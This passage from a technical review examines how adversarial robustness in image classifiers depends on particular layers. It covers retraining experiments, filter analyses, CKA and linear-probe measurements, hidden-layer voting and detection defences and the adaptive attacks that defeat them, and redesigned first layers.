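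Retraining one layer of a robust network without adversarial examples, while the other layers stayed frozen, reduced robustness most when the layer was an early one. Retraining any one main convolution in the first two stages left robust accuracy between 13% and 31%, compared with 33% to 39% in the last stage. Robust late layers evidently depend on receiving the kind of features they were trained on.

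Bakiskan and colleagues also measured the perturbation-to-signal ratio after each convolution and averaged it over images. The ratio rose steeply from layer to layer in the natural network but stayed much lower in the adversarially trained one. The gap between the two networks widened quickly in the early layers and more slowly after that. This supports the view that robust early layers limit the error before it can grow. However, the measurement compares two whole networks, so it does not show that an error as large as the one in a natural network's early layers is enough to cause a wrong answer. Bakiskan and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, so differences of a point or two mean little.

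### What adversarial training does to the filters

Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, compared the 3 × 3 filter weights of 71 robust networks from RobustBench with those of undefended networks of the same architectures. They described every filter as a mixture of nine basic patterns and measured how much the proportions differed between the two groups.

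In the CIFAR networks, the filters differed greatly in the first layer, only slightly in the layers after it, and greatly again in the last fifth of the network. The first-layer difference vanished when Gavrikov and Keuper included filters from the second layer in the comparison. The study left out the larger first-layer filters of ImageNet networks, so its findings about first layers apply only to small images.

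The first layer of a natural network has the usual variety of filters. In almost all the robust networks, many first-layer filters instead compute a weighted sum of the three colour values at a single pixel and ignore its neighbours. Such a filter cannot detect an edge, but an attacker can change its response only slightly. With an epsilon of 8/255, an attacker can change the response of the 3 × 3 edge filter discussed earlier by 63%. A filter that averages the colours of one pixel with brightness 0.5 has a response of 0.5, which the attacker can change by only 0.03, or 6%. This comparison overstates the single-pixel filter's advantage, since much of its response may come from background brightness unrelated to the object.

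Gavrikov and Keuper think these filters and the ReLU together act as thresholds. If the layer subtracts 0.6 from the brightness, the ReLU outputs zero for a pixel at 0.5, with or without the perturbation. In one robust network, they saw perturbations disappear from whole regions, such as a cat or the background behind it. But perturbations to pixels above the threshold still pass through, and an attacker can push a pixel at 0.59 over it. The network still needs edges, so later layers have to find them in the thresholded maps.

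The changes in the last layers are harder to interpret. In natural CIFAR networks, many of the deepest filters look like simple blurs, while those in robust networks are more varied. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that adversarial training, as a harder task, uses capacity that would otherwise go unused. The overall difference between robust and natural filters was 0.55 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.01 on ImageNet, on a scale where zero means no difference. A large change in a layer's weights therefore does not reliably indicate how much that layer contributes to robustness.

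### Layers that fail during adversarial training

Some developers save compute by training against a single-step attack such as FGSM. This can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to almost zero while the network still resists the single-step attack. In *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) tracked this collapse layer by layer in an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 at epsilon 16/255. At several stages of training, they made small random changes to one layer's weights and measured the change in loss.

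Before the collapse, the early layers were less sensitive to these changes than the late ones. When the collapse began, the early layers became sensitive first, and by the end they were the most sensitive by a wide margin. The largest singular values of their filters, which limit how much a filter can amplify its input, had nearly tripled.

Lin and colleagues suspected that a few large weights in the early layers provided a defense that works only against single-step attacks. They removed the largest 10% of the weights in the first five layers of a collapsed network. Accuracy under FGSM dropped by 22 points, while accuracy under PGD rose to 2.65%. Removing large weights from the last few layers had less effect. The recovery under PGD is small, but the opposite changes are informative because the two accuracies usually rise and fall together in a robust network.

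Their remedy disturbs the weights during training so that the network cannot come to rely on such a trick. The disturbance in layer l of a network with L layers has strength

λ_l = β · (1 − (ln l / ln(L + 1))^γ)

where β sets the overall strength and γ how quickly it declines with depth. With 17 layers and γ = 1, the first layer receives the full strength, the ninth about 24% of it and the last only 2%. This prevented the collapse in their tests.

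Robust overfitting is a slower decline that also affects multi-step training, and it seems to involve the later layers. Zeise and Vlaar cite Cianfarani and colleagues, who found that deeper layers overfit during robust training, and Nguyen and colleagues (2024), who reduced the problem by changing how the later layers train. The layers that fail therefore differ between the two kinds of overfitting.

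### Choosing layers by measurement

CLAT, a method that Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT*, tries to find the layers most in need of retraining. It starts from a partly trained robust network and computes for each layer

W_i = average ‖h_i(x + δ) − h_i(x)‖ / N_i

criticality of layer i = W_i / W_{i−1}

where h_i is the output of layer i, N_i is the number of values in that output, and δ is an ordinary PGD perturbation. A layer has a high criticality if the error grows a lot on its way through. CLAT fine-tunes only the most critical layers, which usually contain less than 4% of the weights, and repeats the measurement every ten passes through the training data.

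The selected layers are at many depths. The five most critical layers of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 were numbers 34, 41, 48, 3 and 36. In ResNet-18 they were 11, 10, 4, 2 and 12, and in a 121-layer DenseNet they were 39, 14, 1, 3 and 88. Every list includes early layers, but later layers rank highest in both ResNets.

Fine-tuning the selected layers raised ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.2% to 49.5%. Fine-tuning randomly selected layers lowered it to 40.3%, so the choice of layers matters. Fine-tuning the same critical layers throughout gave 46.1%, so part of the benefit comes from switching to other layers once a layer has improved.

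These lists are compatible with the experiments that favour early layers. Gopal and colleagues made their measurements after 50 rounds of adversarial training, when most of the necessary changes to the early layers may already have happened. The criticality index also has biases. It does not compare the error with the clean signal, so, like a layer's gain, it depends on how the weights are scaled. Dividing by N_i raises the scores of layers that reduce the number of values. If the number of values halves and the typical error per value stays the same, the index is about 1.4 instead of 1. The first layer has no previous W to divide by, so Gopal and colleagues use W_1 itself, which is not comparable with the other scores.

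### Retraining only batch normalisation

Batch normalisation layers typically contain less than 0.2% of a network's trainable weights, but changing them can affect robustness considerably. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) found that adding these layers made networks less robust to both noise and attacks. Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, found that adversarially fine-tuning only the batch normalisation layers of a naturally trained network gave moderate robustness on CIFAR-10, but training only those layers in a network with random filters did not.

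A naturally trained network therefore already contains some features that a robust classifier can use. Changing the relative strengths of these features can make the network more robust without changing any convolution, in the early layers or elsewhere, but full robustness requires more than this.

After experiments with partial adversarial pre-training, Zeise and Vlaar (2025) attributed an outsized effect to batch normalisation layers, and some of the results from Bakiskan and colleagues fit this. Retraining the first batch normalisation layer of the robust ResNet on clean images lowered its robust accuracy from 48.4% to 34.9%, although that layer has only 128 trainable parameters. The loss was smaller for most of the later batch normalisation layers, and for one it was only one percentage point. However, retraining a convolution on clean images generally did more harm than retraining the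 batch normalisation layer that follows it.

### Whether robust early layers protect the rest

If robust early layers guaranteed a robust network, developers could save compute by training only those layers adversarially. *A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness* tries to establish when this holds. It calls the first j layers semirobust if some classifier G attached to them still gives the right answer on average under the worst permitted attack:

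average of [ minimum over δ of y · G(h_j(x + δ)) ] ≥ γ

Here y is the correct label, +1 or −1 when there are two classes, and h_j is the output of layer j. According to the theorem, the rest of the network is robust if the early layers are semirobust and each later layer meets two conditions. First, its output must share a minimum amount of information with the previous layer's output. Second, a classifier attached to it must do better on attacked images, by a fixed margin, than one attached to the previous layer.

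The second condition nearly assumes the conclusion. If every later layer handles attacked images better than the one before it, the end of the network will be robust almost by definition. The first condition is easier to check, but it doesn't distinguish robust networks from fragile ones. In the paper's measurements, natural late layers often shared as much information with their neighbours as robust ones did, and the paper acknowledges that this measure may not capture everything that matters.

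The accompanying experiments are more useful than the theorem. They combine the early layers of a robust network with the late layers of a natural one, and then adversarially fine-tune only the late layers. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack at epsilon 8/255:

| Network and dataset | Natural late layers | Fully robust network | Combined network | After fine-tuning the late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
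| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 39.5% | 32.1% | 39.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 12 | 39.5% | 16.6% | 40.1% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 4 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 21.3% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 12 | 20.3% | 0.1% | 21.5% |

Robust early layers do not guarantee a robust network. In the WideResNet, four natural layers at the end destroyed most of the robustness, even though about 30 robust layers came before them. But the late layers recovered after one to eight passes through the training data on average. Repairing a network whose early layers are natural is much harder, because late layers cannot learn robustly behind too many frozen natural ones. This asymmetry is a better argument for starting with the early layers than the claim that they are sufficient.

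### Vision transformers

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating these experiments on a transformer, in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*. Starting at the input, they replaced one part of CLIP's image encoder after another with the corresponding part of FARE, a version of CLIP adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet. They attacked each resulting encoder at epsilon 4/255. On Caltech256, a set of photographs of everyday objects, replacing only the patch embedding raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 55.0%. Replacing the first block's attention module as well raised it to 80.7%, and further replacements added little.

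Nie and colleagues also found that FARE's patch embedding responds more strongly to coarse patterns and less to fine ones than the original CLIP's, so it acts partly as a blur. The output of FARE's first attention module barely depends on the image. The module's outputs for a plain white image and for 500 random images had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, against 0.37 in the original. FARE's first block does not closely resemble any block of the original, while the original's early blocks resemble FARE's third to sixth. FARE therefore seems to extract edges and textures in later blocks, much as robust CIFAR networks, with their single-pixel filters, detect edges in later layers.

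Replacing CLIP's deeper layers with FARE's reduced accuracy on data unlike ImageNet. On a set of flower photographs, both clean and robust accuracy fell as more layers were replaced. Nie and colleagues conclude that developers should change only CLIP's first layers.

The comparison of internal features does not depend on any attack, but the robust accuracies look too high. FARE's average accuracy over 16 datasets fell only about three points under attack, from 56.2% to 52.8%, while the leading ImageNet networks lose between 13 and 20 points at the same epsilon. Putting a fixed blur in front of the original CLIP gave 57.5% robust accuracy on Caltech256, although an adaptive attack should be able to defeat a blur. One training-free version of the defence scored 39.2% under PGD but 48.4% under AutoAttack, which is supposed to be stronger. Such results could occur if the perturbations were computed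 on the original CLIP and transferred to the altered versions, in which case replacing the embedding might mainly stop the transfer. However, AutoAttack normally runs against the defended network itself. Until someone repeats the experiment with adaptive attacks, it is only tentative evidence that robustness in transformers comes from the first layers.

Despite its title, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied robustness to common corruptions, not adversarial attacks. Fine-tuning on these corruptions changed where the transformers directed their attention but did not fundamentally change the features they used. The gains in robustness did not carry over to types of corruption absent from training.

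### A repair does not locate the damage

The layers that must change to make a network robust are not necessarily the layers where an attack does its damage. Suppose an early layer outputs two features. Feature A is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and feature B is 0.02 for dogs and −0.02 for cats. The later layer computes a score of 50 × B and answers "dog" if the score is positive. On an image of a dog, an attacker who can shift each feature by up to 0.04 can change B from 0.02 to −0.02, which changes the score from 1 to −1. This changes the early features by only about 4% of their combined size, but it makes the answer wrong.

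Retraining the early layer with the later one frozen works, because the early layer can learn to send a copy of A in place of B. Retraining the later layer with the early one frozen also works, because the later layer can learn to use A. The fault lies in the combination of a weak feature and a layer that relies on it. Each experiment shows where a repair is possible, but not where the error becomes large.

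Real networks show the same separation. With a natural first stage, the ResNet of Bakiskan and colleagues loses most of its robustness if the later layers are frozen, but only five points if they are trained to use that stage's features. In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) measured the damage and tested a repair in the same type of network, a vision transformer with 12 blocks. The attack changed the features of the first three blocks very little and those of the last three a great deal. Their defence nevertheless acts on earlier layers. It finds units that are important to the network's output on attacked images but not on clean ones, and multiplies their activations by a small factor such as 0.1.

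Islam and colleagues report 77.8% accuracy on attacked images with this defence and no retraining. They used only 200 test images per dataset and appear to have computed the attacks on the undefended network, so an adaptive attack might well do better. The result is still a counterexample to the inference, since reducing a small error in the early layers can prevent a large one in the later layers.

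A network can even become more robust with all its original layers frozen. In *Robustness Tokens*, Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025) added a few trained vectors to the list of patches that a transformer processes and left its weights unchanged. They report much better resistance to white-box attacks with almost no loss of performance on other tasks. The added vectors influence every block through attention, so this result doesn't show which block made the network vulnerable.

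## How much early features change under attack

Ordinary attacks, which aim only at the final label, usually leave an image's early features almost unchanged. Islam and colleagues found this in a vision transformer, and others have found it in convolutional networks using quite different measurements. The pattern has also inspired a defence and several detectors. Their performance against an attacker who knows about them is a good test of what the pattern means.

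### Comparing features layer by layer

Cianfarani, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, used a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). It starts from two tables of features, X for the clean images and Y for the attacked ones, with a row for each image and a column for each unit. After subtracting each column's average,

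CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is the same as listing how similar every pair of images is in X, making the same list for Y, and taking the cosine similarity of the two lists. CKA is 1 if the layer arranges the attacked images relative to one another exactly as it arranges the clean ones. It is close to 0 if the two arrangements are unrelated.

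Cianfarani and colleagues ran 20-step PGD against a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 at epsilon 8/255, and against ResNet-50 networks on Imagenette and Imagewoof at 4/255. In the naturally trained networks, CKA stayed high in the early layers and fell almost to zero by the last one. On Imagenette and Imagewoof, up to a third of the layers hardly changed. These layers did not help the networks classify attacked images. The naturally trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 94.9% on clean images to 0% under attack. In adversarially trained networks, CKA stayed high until roughly the last ten layers.

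CKA is lenient. For a layer with a single feature, it equals the squared correlation between the clean and attacked values. An error that is uncorrelated with the feature and 5% as large gives a score of 1/(1 + 0.05²), or 0.9975, and one 30% as large still gives 0.92. Small pixel changes therefore almost guarantee a high score in the first layers. CKA also ignores any error that is the same for every image, because the formula subtracts averages. A universal perturbation adds such an error to the output of the first convolution, so CKA there would be 1 however large the perturbation was, as long as no pixel reached pure black or white.

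A more serious weakness is that CKA gives most weight to the directions in which features vary most. Ding and colleagues had already found that CKA can miss the deletion of feature directions that matter a great deal for accuracy. Cianfarani and colleagues argue that this does not affect their results because they never delete directions. But CKA could also miss an attack that corrupts an important direction with little variance.

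They also used CKA to study why attacks computed on robust networks transfer poorly to natural ones. They gave the same attacked images to both networks and found that the similarity between their features dropped immediately after the first layer. They concluded that the perturbations distort the natural network very differently from the robust one, even in the early layers. However, the two kinds of network also have dissimilar features for clean images, so the drop may have little to do with the attack.

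### Classifiers attached to hidden layers

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tested which class can be predicted from the hidden features of an attacked image. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet152 on CIFAR-10, froze it, and trained a linear probe (a linear classifier) on the output of each layer. They then attacked the complete network at epsilon 8/255.

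On 128 attacked images, most of the probes were nearly as accurate as on clean images. Only the probes on the very last layers failed, and the probability of the attacker's target class rose only there. Therefore, if the network labels an attacked image of a dog as a car, a simple classifier would still label it a dog from the features in most of the hidden layers.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan then attacked individual probes, using 512 images. The attacked probe's accuracy fell to zero, even when the probe was on one of the first layers. Attacks on early probes mainly harmed other early probes, and attacks on middle and late probes followed the same pattern.

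The early features are therefore not particularly hard to attack. An ordinary attack changes them little because it can change the label without doing so. In the experiment, errors that completely fooled an early probe often left later probes unharmed, which counts against the idea that any error in the early layers grows until the network fails. Ban and Dong's first-layer perturbation did much more damage to later layers, but it was larger, about 13/255, and maximized the first layer's activations, whereas an attack on a probe only has to move the features along the few directions that the probe uses.

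A probe that stays accurate under attack does not guarantee that the next layer receives usable input. The probe learns to rely on whichever features separate the classes best on their own, while the next layer may rely on others. The choice of probe also matters. As *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains, some researchers prefer simple probes, so that any success is due to the features and not the probe. Others prefer the most expressive probe available, because a weak one underestimates how much information is present. Linear probes on early layers are fairly inaccurate even on clean images, so they give only a rough idea of what an attack has changed there.

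### Where the decline begins

Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024), in *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that differences between clean and attacked images emerge early. On a t-SNE map of each layer's features, they counted a clean image and its attacked copy as overlapping if the two were closer together than the clean image was to any clean image of another class. The layer's score is the share of pairs that overlap, so a score of 1 means that every attacked copy stayed near its original by this measure.

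Valentim and colleagues tested two natural CIFAR-10 networks: a WideResNet with 28 convolutional layers and DENSER, a network with ten convolutional layers designed by evolutionary search. The first layers of both scored close to 1. In the WideResNet, the score dropped most in the last of the three groups of blocks. Under the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel, it was almost zero everywhere after the first block of that group. Valentim and colleagues used "early" to mean that the decline begins in the convolutional layers and not only in the final classification layer. Their WideResNet results are thus close to those of Cianfarani and colleagues.

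DENSER was the exception. Under the per-pixel limit, its score dropped sharply at an early convolution, returned almost to 1 a few layers later, and fell to zero near the end. A later layer cannot restore information that an earlier one has lost, so the early features must still have contained enough to tell the classes apart. The error may have been large compared with the differences between classes at that convolution, and the next layers may then have damped it. The dip could also come from t-SNE's unreliable distances, and so could the early separation in Siddiqui and Breuel's maps.

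Valentim and colleagues repeated their measurements on ten random halves of the test set but used only one trained copy of each network. When they retrained the WideResNet, they could not reproduce the published copy's results, so the exact depth of the decline may depend on how a network was trained.

### A vote among hidden layers

If an attack on the final label leaves most hidden layers intact, a network could still classify the image by combining predictions from those layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence uses this idea together with a change to the input.

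The input change replaces the image with a stack of four copies at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, all enlarged to the same size. Each copy gets random noise, a shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour. The eye's constant small movements, which give the brain many slightly different views of the same object, inspired this design. A new first convolution takes all 12 colour channels at once, and the whole network is then fine-tuned at a low learning rate.

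The voting rule, CrossMax, is meant to stop one badly fooled layer from deciding the result. Suppose four hidden classifiers give "dog" a score of 3 and "car" a score of 1, while a fifth, which the attacker has fooled, gives them 0 and 20. A simple average gives 2.4 for "dog" and 4.8 for "car", so the attacker wins. CrossMax works as follows:

1. Subtract each classifier's highest score from all its scores. The first four now have 0 for "dog" and −2 for "car", and the fifth has −20 and 0.
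2. Subtract each class's highest score across the classifiers. Here both are already 0, so nothing changes.
3. For each class, take the third-highest remaining score. This gives 0 for "dog" and −2 for "car", so "dog" wins.

The rule borrows from auctions in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, which removes the advantage of an extreme bid. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported these robust accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255, without any adversarial training:

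| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-resolution input only | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| With votes from hidden layers | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Three such networks combined | 71.9% | 48.2% |

The CIFAR-10 figures come from 128 images, so even the best is uncertain by about four points. The 53.1% accuracy for the version with hidden-layer votes under the full attack suite may also be too high, because one attack in the suite lowered accuracy to 43.8% by itself. This probably happened because the network draws new noise each time it runs, so an image that fooled it once may not do so again.

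CrossMax also makes gradients much less useful. In the example, the score for "car" depends on whichever classifier is third, so slightly raising another classifier's score has no effect. When the order changes, the gradient suddenly switches to a different classifier. The adaptive attack by Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving CrossMax out when computing the perturbation. It cut the released version's accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. A second attack, which began with perturbations three times over the limit and gradually shrank them to fit, left accuracy at 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100.

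Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the original evaluation could have found such weaknesses. They replaced the network's last layer with one built so that every test image had an adversarial image nearby, then ran the original attack. The attack found one in only 60% of cases.

Perturbations against the defence often resemble the target class, as they do in many robust networks, and this had been one reason to trust it. Zhang and colleagues showed that a network with this property can still have little robustness.

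Zhang and colleagues' result refutes the claim that an attacker cannot fool enough layers at once. It is consistent with the original probe measurements, which cover attacks on the final label alone. They did not attack the combination of three networks behind the 71.9% figure because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released it. Zhang and colleagues also consider the multi-resolution input useful for other purposes, such as generating images from a classifier and producing attacks that transfer to large vision-language models.

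### Detecting attacks from uneven change

A detector has an easier task than a robust classifier because it only has to flag an attacked image, not label it correctly. If early features stay close to those of the original image while late features move towards those of another class, a detector could look for the mismatch between them.

Mumcu and Yilmaz (2025), in *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data*, train a small network m on clean images to predict the features just before the class scores from features in earlier layers. The detection score is the prediction error:

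score = ‖m(v) − h_late(x)‖²

where v contains parts of the outputs of three earlier layers. On an attacked image, m receives features that still resemble the original class and predicts late features to match, but the actual late features are different.

The choice of layers involves a compromise. The first layer changes least under attack, but it is hard to predict the late features from it. A layer near the end makes the prediction easy, but the attack has already changed that layer too. Mumcu and Yilmaz compared several choices in DeiT, a vision transformer, on CIFAR-100. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random attacked image gets a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

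| Layers used for the prediction | PGD | PIF, a patch-based attack |
|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | 0.697 | 0.744 |
| Fifth, sixth and seventh | 0.867 | 0.972 |
| Eighth, 13th and 17th | 0.751 | 0.746 |
| Last attention layer | 0.567 | 0.521 |

The detector's AUROC averaged 0.98 across six networks, two datasets and seven attacks that were not designed to evade it. The best of the other fast detectors averaged 0.64.

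For an adaptive attack, Mumcu and Yilmaz ran 200 steps of PGD to raise the classifier's loss while keeping the detector's error low:

maximise L_classifier − λ · L_detector

The AUROC fell to about 0.80. The paper considers this good for such a difficult setting, but it more likely reflects a weak attack than a strong detector. The AUROC was 0.81 at epsilon 4/255 and still 0.81 at 128/255, where the attacker can change every pixel by half its range. An attack that works properly should do much better with a limit 32 times as large. The attack also used only one value of λ, and the detector shuffles its inputs at random during the test, which can make a single gradient misleading.

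*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an attack causes large changes at only a few layers. Its detector combines two tests, both of which need only clean images for training. The first reconstructs the features of earlier layers from the last hidden layer, and treats an image as suspicious if the reconstruction errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. The second applies slight transformations to the image and compares the change in the network's confidence with the change in its hidden features. If the confidence changes a lot while the features barely change, the image is probably close to a class boundary, as many attacked images are.

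The combined detector had an AUROC of at least 0.96 against each of five standard attacks on a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10. In the same test, an older detector that compares an image with its nearest neighbours in hidden layers had an AUROC of only 0.51 against PGD. That is surprisingly low if the hidden features of attacked images still resemble those of the original class, though it may be partly due to how the older detector combines the layers.

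Yun and colleagues' measurements only partly support their assumption. FGSM and AutoAttack produced sharp peaks in the reconstruction error at certain layers, but PGD and the square-patch attack produced smooth curves similar to those of clean images. Yun and colleagues conclude that these last two attacks mainly affect the class scores. This interpretation makes the assumption hard to disprove, because an attack that causes no peak in the hidden layers is taken to cause a large shift at the last step.

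They tested the detector with Orthogonal-PGD, an adaptive attack that tries to make progress against the classifier without raising the detection score. Robust accuracy here is the share of images on which the attacker fails to get a wrong label past the detector. The two thresholds wrongly flag 5% and 50% of clean images:

| Detector | Epsilon 0.01, 5% flagged | Epsilon 8/255, 5% flagged | Epsilon 8/255, 50% flagged |
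|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | 75.4% | 33.7% | 80.8% |
| BEYOND, which uses a separate large network | 88.4% | 13.8% | 48.2% |
| DLA, which monitors hidden activations | 62.6% | 0.0% | 28.2% |

An epsilon of 0.01 is only about 2.5/255. At the usual 8/255, the attacker beat Yun and colleagues' detector on about two thirds of the images, unless the detector was set to reject half of all clean images. The detector did better than the others, but fell far short of the near-perfect scores against attacks that ignore the detector.

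### The best that any later layers could do

These measurements all depend on a particular attack or a particular classifier. Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, instead asked how robust a network could be if it kept its first layers and had the best possible later ones. If f is the part of the network up to the chosen layer, the smallest perturbation that makes images u and v collide, meaning that their features become identical, is

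ε*(u, v) = minimum of max(‖ũ − u‖, ‖ṽ − v‖) over all ũ and ṽ with f(ũ) = f(ṽ)

Bhagoji and colleagues measured perturbations by their total ℓ2 size. With no layers, the smallest perturbations that make two images collide move both to their midpoint, so ε* is half the distance between them. A layer lowers ε* if it discards some of the difference. For example, suppose two images have two pixel values each, u = (1, 4) and v = (9, −5). They are about 12.04 apart, so ε* is 6.02 without a layer. A ReLU sets the −5 to zero, so moving u to (4, 0) and v to (4, −5) gives both the output (4, 0). Each move has length 5, so the ReLU reduces ε* from 6.02 to 5.

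Bhagoji and colleagues derive a limit on accuracy by linking any two images from different classes that can collide within the attacker's budget. For each linked pair, the probabilities of classifying the two images correctly can add up to at most 1. Suppose one dog image can collide with either of two cat images, and a second dog image cannot collide with anything. The best strategy misclassifies the first dog and gets the other three images right, so no later layers can exceed 75% accuracy on these four images.

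Finding the collision that needs the smallest perturbation is difficult in a network with ReLUs. The search starts from the midpoint and solves a simpler problem in which each ReLU is fixed on or off. It then switches the ReLUs that prevent further progress and repeats. Every collision it finds is real, but it can miss collisions that need smaller perturbations, which would make a layer look more robust than it is. A version of PGD was far worse at finding collisions.

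Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to small networks on two-class versions of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. In a fully connected network with hidden layers of 300 and 200 units, the results on MNIST were:

- The first linear layer immediately raised the lowest loss that any later layers could achieve. It reduces 784 pixels to 300 values.
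- The first ReLU raised it considerably further, in both naturally and adversarially trained networks.
- The second linear layer added little.
- The second ReLU added a measurable amount, especially in the natural network.

Halving or quartering the width of the layers made the features less robust. Adversarial training generally made them more robust, though the benefit shrank as the training perturbations grew. In small networks whose first layer is narrower than the image, the early layers permanently lose some of the information that a robust classifier would need. This is direct evidence that early layers can limit robustness, but only in networks of this kind.

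In a convolutional network on the same data, the first convolution had no effect on the limit, because the method treats a layer as perfect if later layers could undo it, however awkward its features are. Suppose a layer divides its most useful feature by 1,000 and leaves the rest unchanged. The next layer could multiply that feature by 1,000, so the limit stays the same, although ordinary training might never find this solution. Real early layers are close to being reversible in this way. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* reports that researchers who reconstruct images from hidden features find that shallow layers preserve photographic detail.

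The random projection that Wang and Cullina apply before looking for collisions addresses this problem. Each projected value is a random mixture of all the features. The useful feature that the layer divided by 1,000 contributes almost nothing to any mixture, while an attacker's changes to the other features contribute fully, so collisions become easy to produce. If a layer expresses the difference between classes strongly across many features, that difference remains after the projection. The method therefore distinguishes between convolutional layers that all looked perfect before. However, it no longer gives a strict limit on the original network, because later layers do not have to work from a random mixture.

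### A small change in a sensitive direction

The two-feature example from the discussion of retraining shows how these measurements can all find a healthy early layer in a network that fails. Feature A is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, feature B is 0.02 for dogs and −0.02 for cats, and the later layer computes the score 50 × B. The attacker can shift each feature by up to 0.04. Suppose there are two dog photographs and two cat photographs, and the attacker reverses the sign of B in one of each. The measurements are then:

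| Measurement | Early features | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Change in an attacked image, relative to its clean features | 4% | 200% |
| CKA between the clean and attacked sets | 1.00 | 0 |
| Accuracy of a linear probe on the four images | 100% | 50% |
| Shift per feature needed for a dog and a cat to collide | 1 | 0.02 |

The probe on the early features relies almost entirely on A, which the attack does not change. CKA is close to 1 because A accounts for nearly all the variation between images. A collision in the early features would need a shift 25 times larger than the attacker can make, and fewer than 3% of random projections onto a single value would make a collision possible. These results are correct, but they do not account for the later layer, which ignores A and multiplies B by 50.

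The direction of the error matters even more in a layer with many features. With 10,000 features, an error of the same total size in a random direction would typically shift B by only 0.0004 and the score by 0.02, while the attacker's error shifts the score by 2. A relative change of 4% can therefore be harmless or make the network fail, depending on its direction.

In the example, the attacker cannot change A, so a vote that included an early probe, or a detector that compared A with the score, would work even against an adaptive attack. Real networks are less robust than this. Attacks on individual probes reduced their accuracy to zero, and adaptive attacks defeated the hidden-layer vote on most images and the best detector on about two thirds. An attacker can therefore change much of what ordinary attacks leave intact in the hidden layers. This may also be why later layers in the retraining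 experiments could learn to work with a natural first stage but did much worse with two natural stages.

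## Redesigned first layers and edge maps as defences

Some defences change the network's first layer so that less of an adversarial perturbation gets through, and others give the classifier an edge map instead of the photograph. The evidence for these designs is strongest when developers combine them with adversarial training. Without it, many of the reported gains apply only to very small perturbations or were measured against weak attacks.

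### Wide filters and max pooling

Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2025), in *First Line of Defense*, replaced only the first layer of several networks and, in most cases, trained the networks on clean images alone. In ResNet20, a small network for CIFAR-10, they replaced the first layer's 16 filters of 3 × 3 pixels with 256 filters of 15 × 15 pixels, followed by max pooling over a 5 × 5 window, so the rest of the network receives more feature maps, and smoother ones.

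The idea comes from signal processing, where averaging over more pixels reduces random noise. The argument is weaker against an attacker, whose advantage over random noise grows with the number of weights in a filter. If the weights are equal in size, this advantage rises from a factor of about 5 in the original filters to 26 in the new ones, which have 675 weights each.

At epsilon 1/255, the new layer raised ResNet20's accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.4% to 55.1%. Clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 83.1%. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is eight times larger, and the supplement to the 2024 version of *First line of defense* shows what happens on the way there:

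| Epsilon | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60.0% | 60.2% | 55.2% |
| 2/255 | 40.2% | 36.8% | 27.1% |
| 4/255 | 21.8% | 11.0% | 3.0% |
| 8/255 | 12.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

The original network's accuracy had already fallen to 0.06% at a perturbation size of 2/255. The new layer lets the network withstand perturbations perhaps two or three times as large, but does not protect it at the standard limit.

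At 1/255, 40 steps of PGD did no more damage than a single step of FGSM, and the same happened with the new layer in VGG16, EfficientNet-B0 and a WideResNet. This is a standard warning sign of gradient masking, but the loss may also be almost linear over such a short distance, which would make one step nearly the best possible attack. AutoAttack did five points more damage than PGD, which suggests that PGD missed some adversarial images. Max pooling could be partly responsible, because it passes a gradient back only to the largest value in each window, so the gradient doesn't show when another value is close to overtaking it. But PGD also fell 15 points short of AutoAttack on the original ResNet20, so its settings or its loss were probably poor even without the new layer.

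Suresh and colleagues report no attack designed for their layer. An obvious one would replace max pooling with a smooth average of the largest values when computing gradients. This attack might lower the 55.1% accuracy somewhat, but a total collapse at 1/255 seems unlikely because the layer uses no randomness and AutoAttack already includes an attack that doesn't use gradients.

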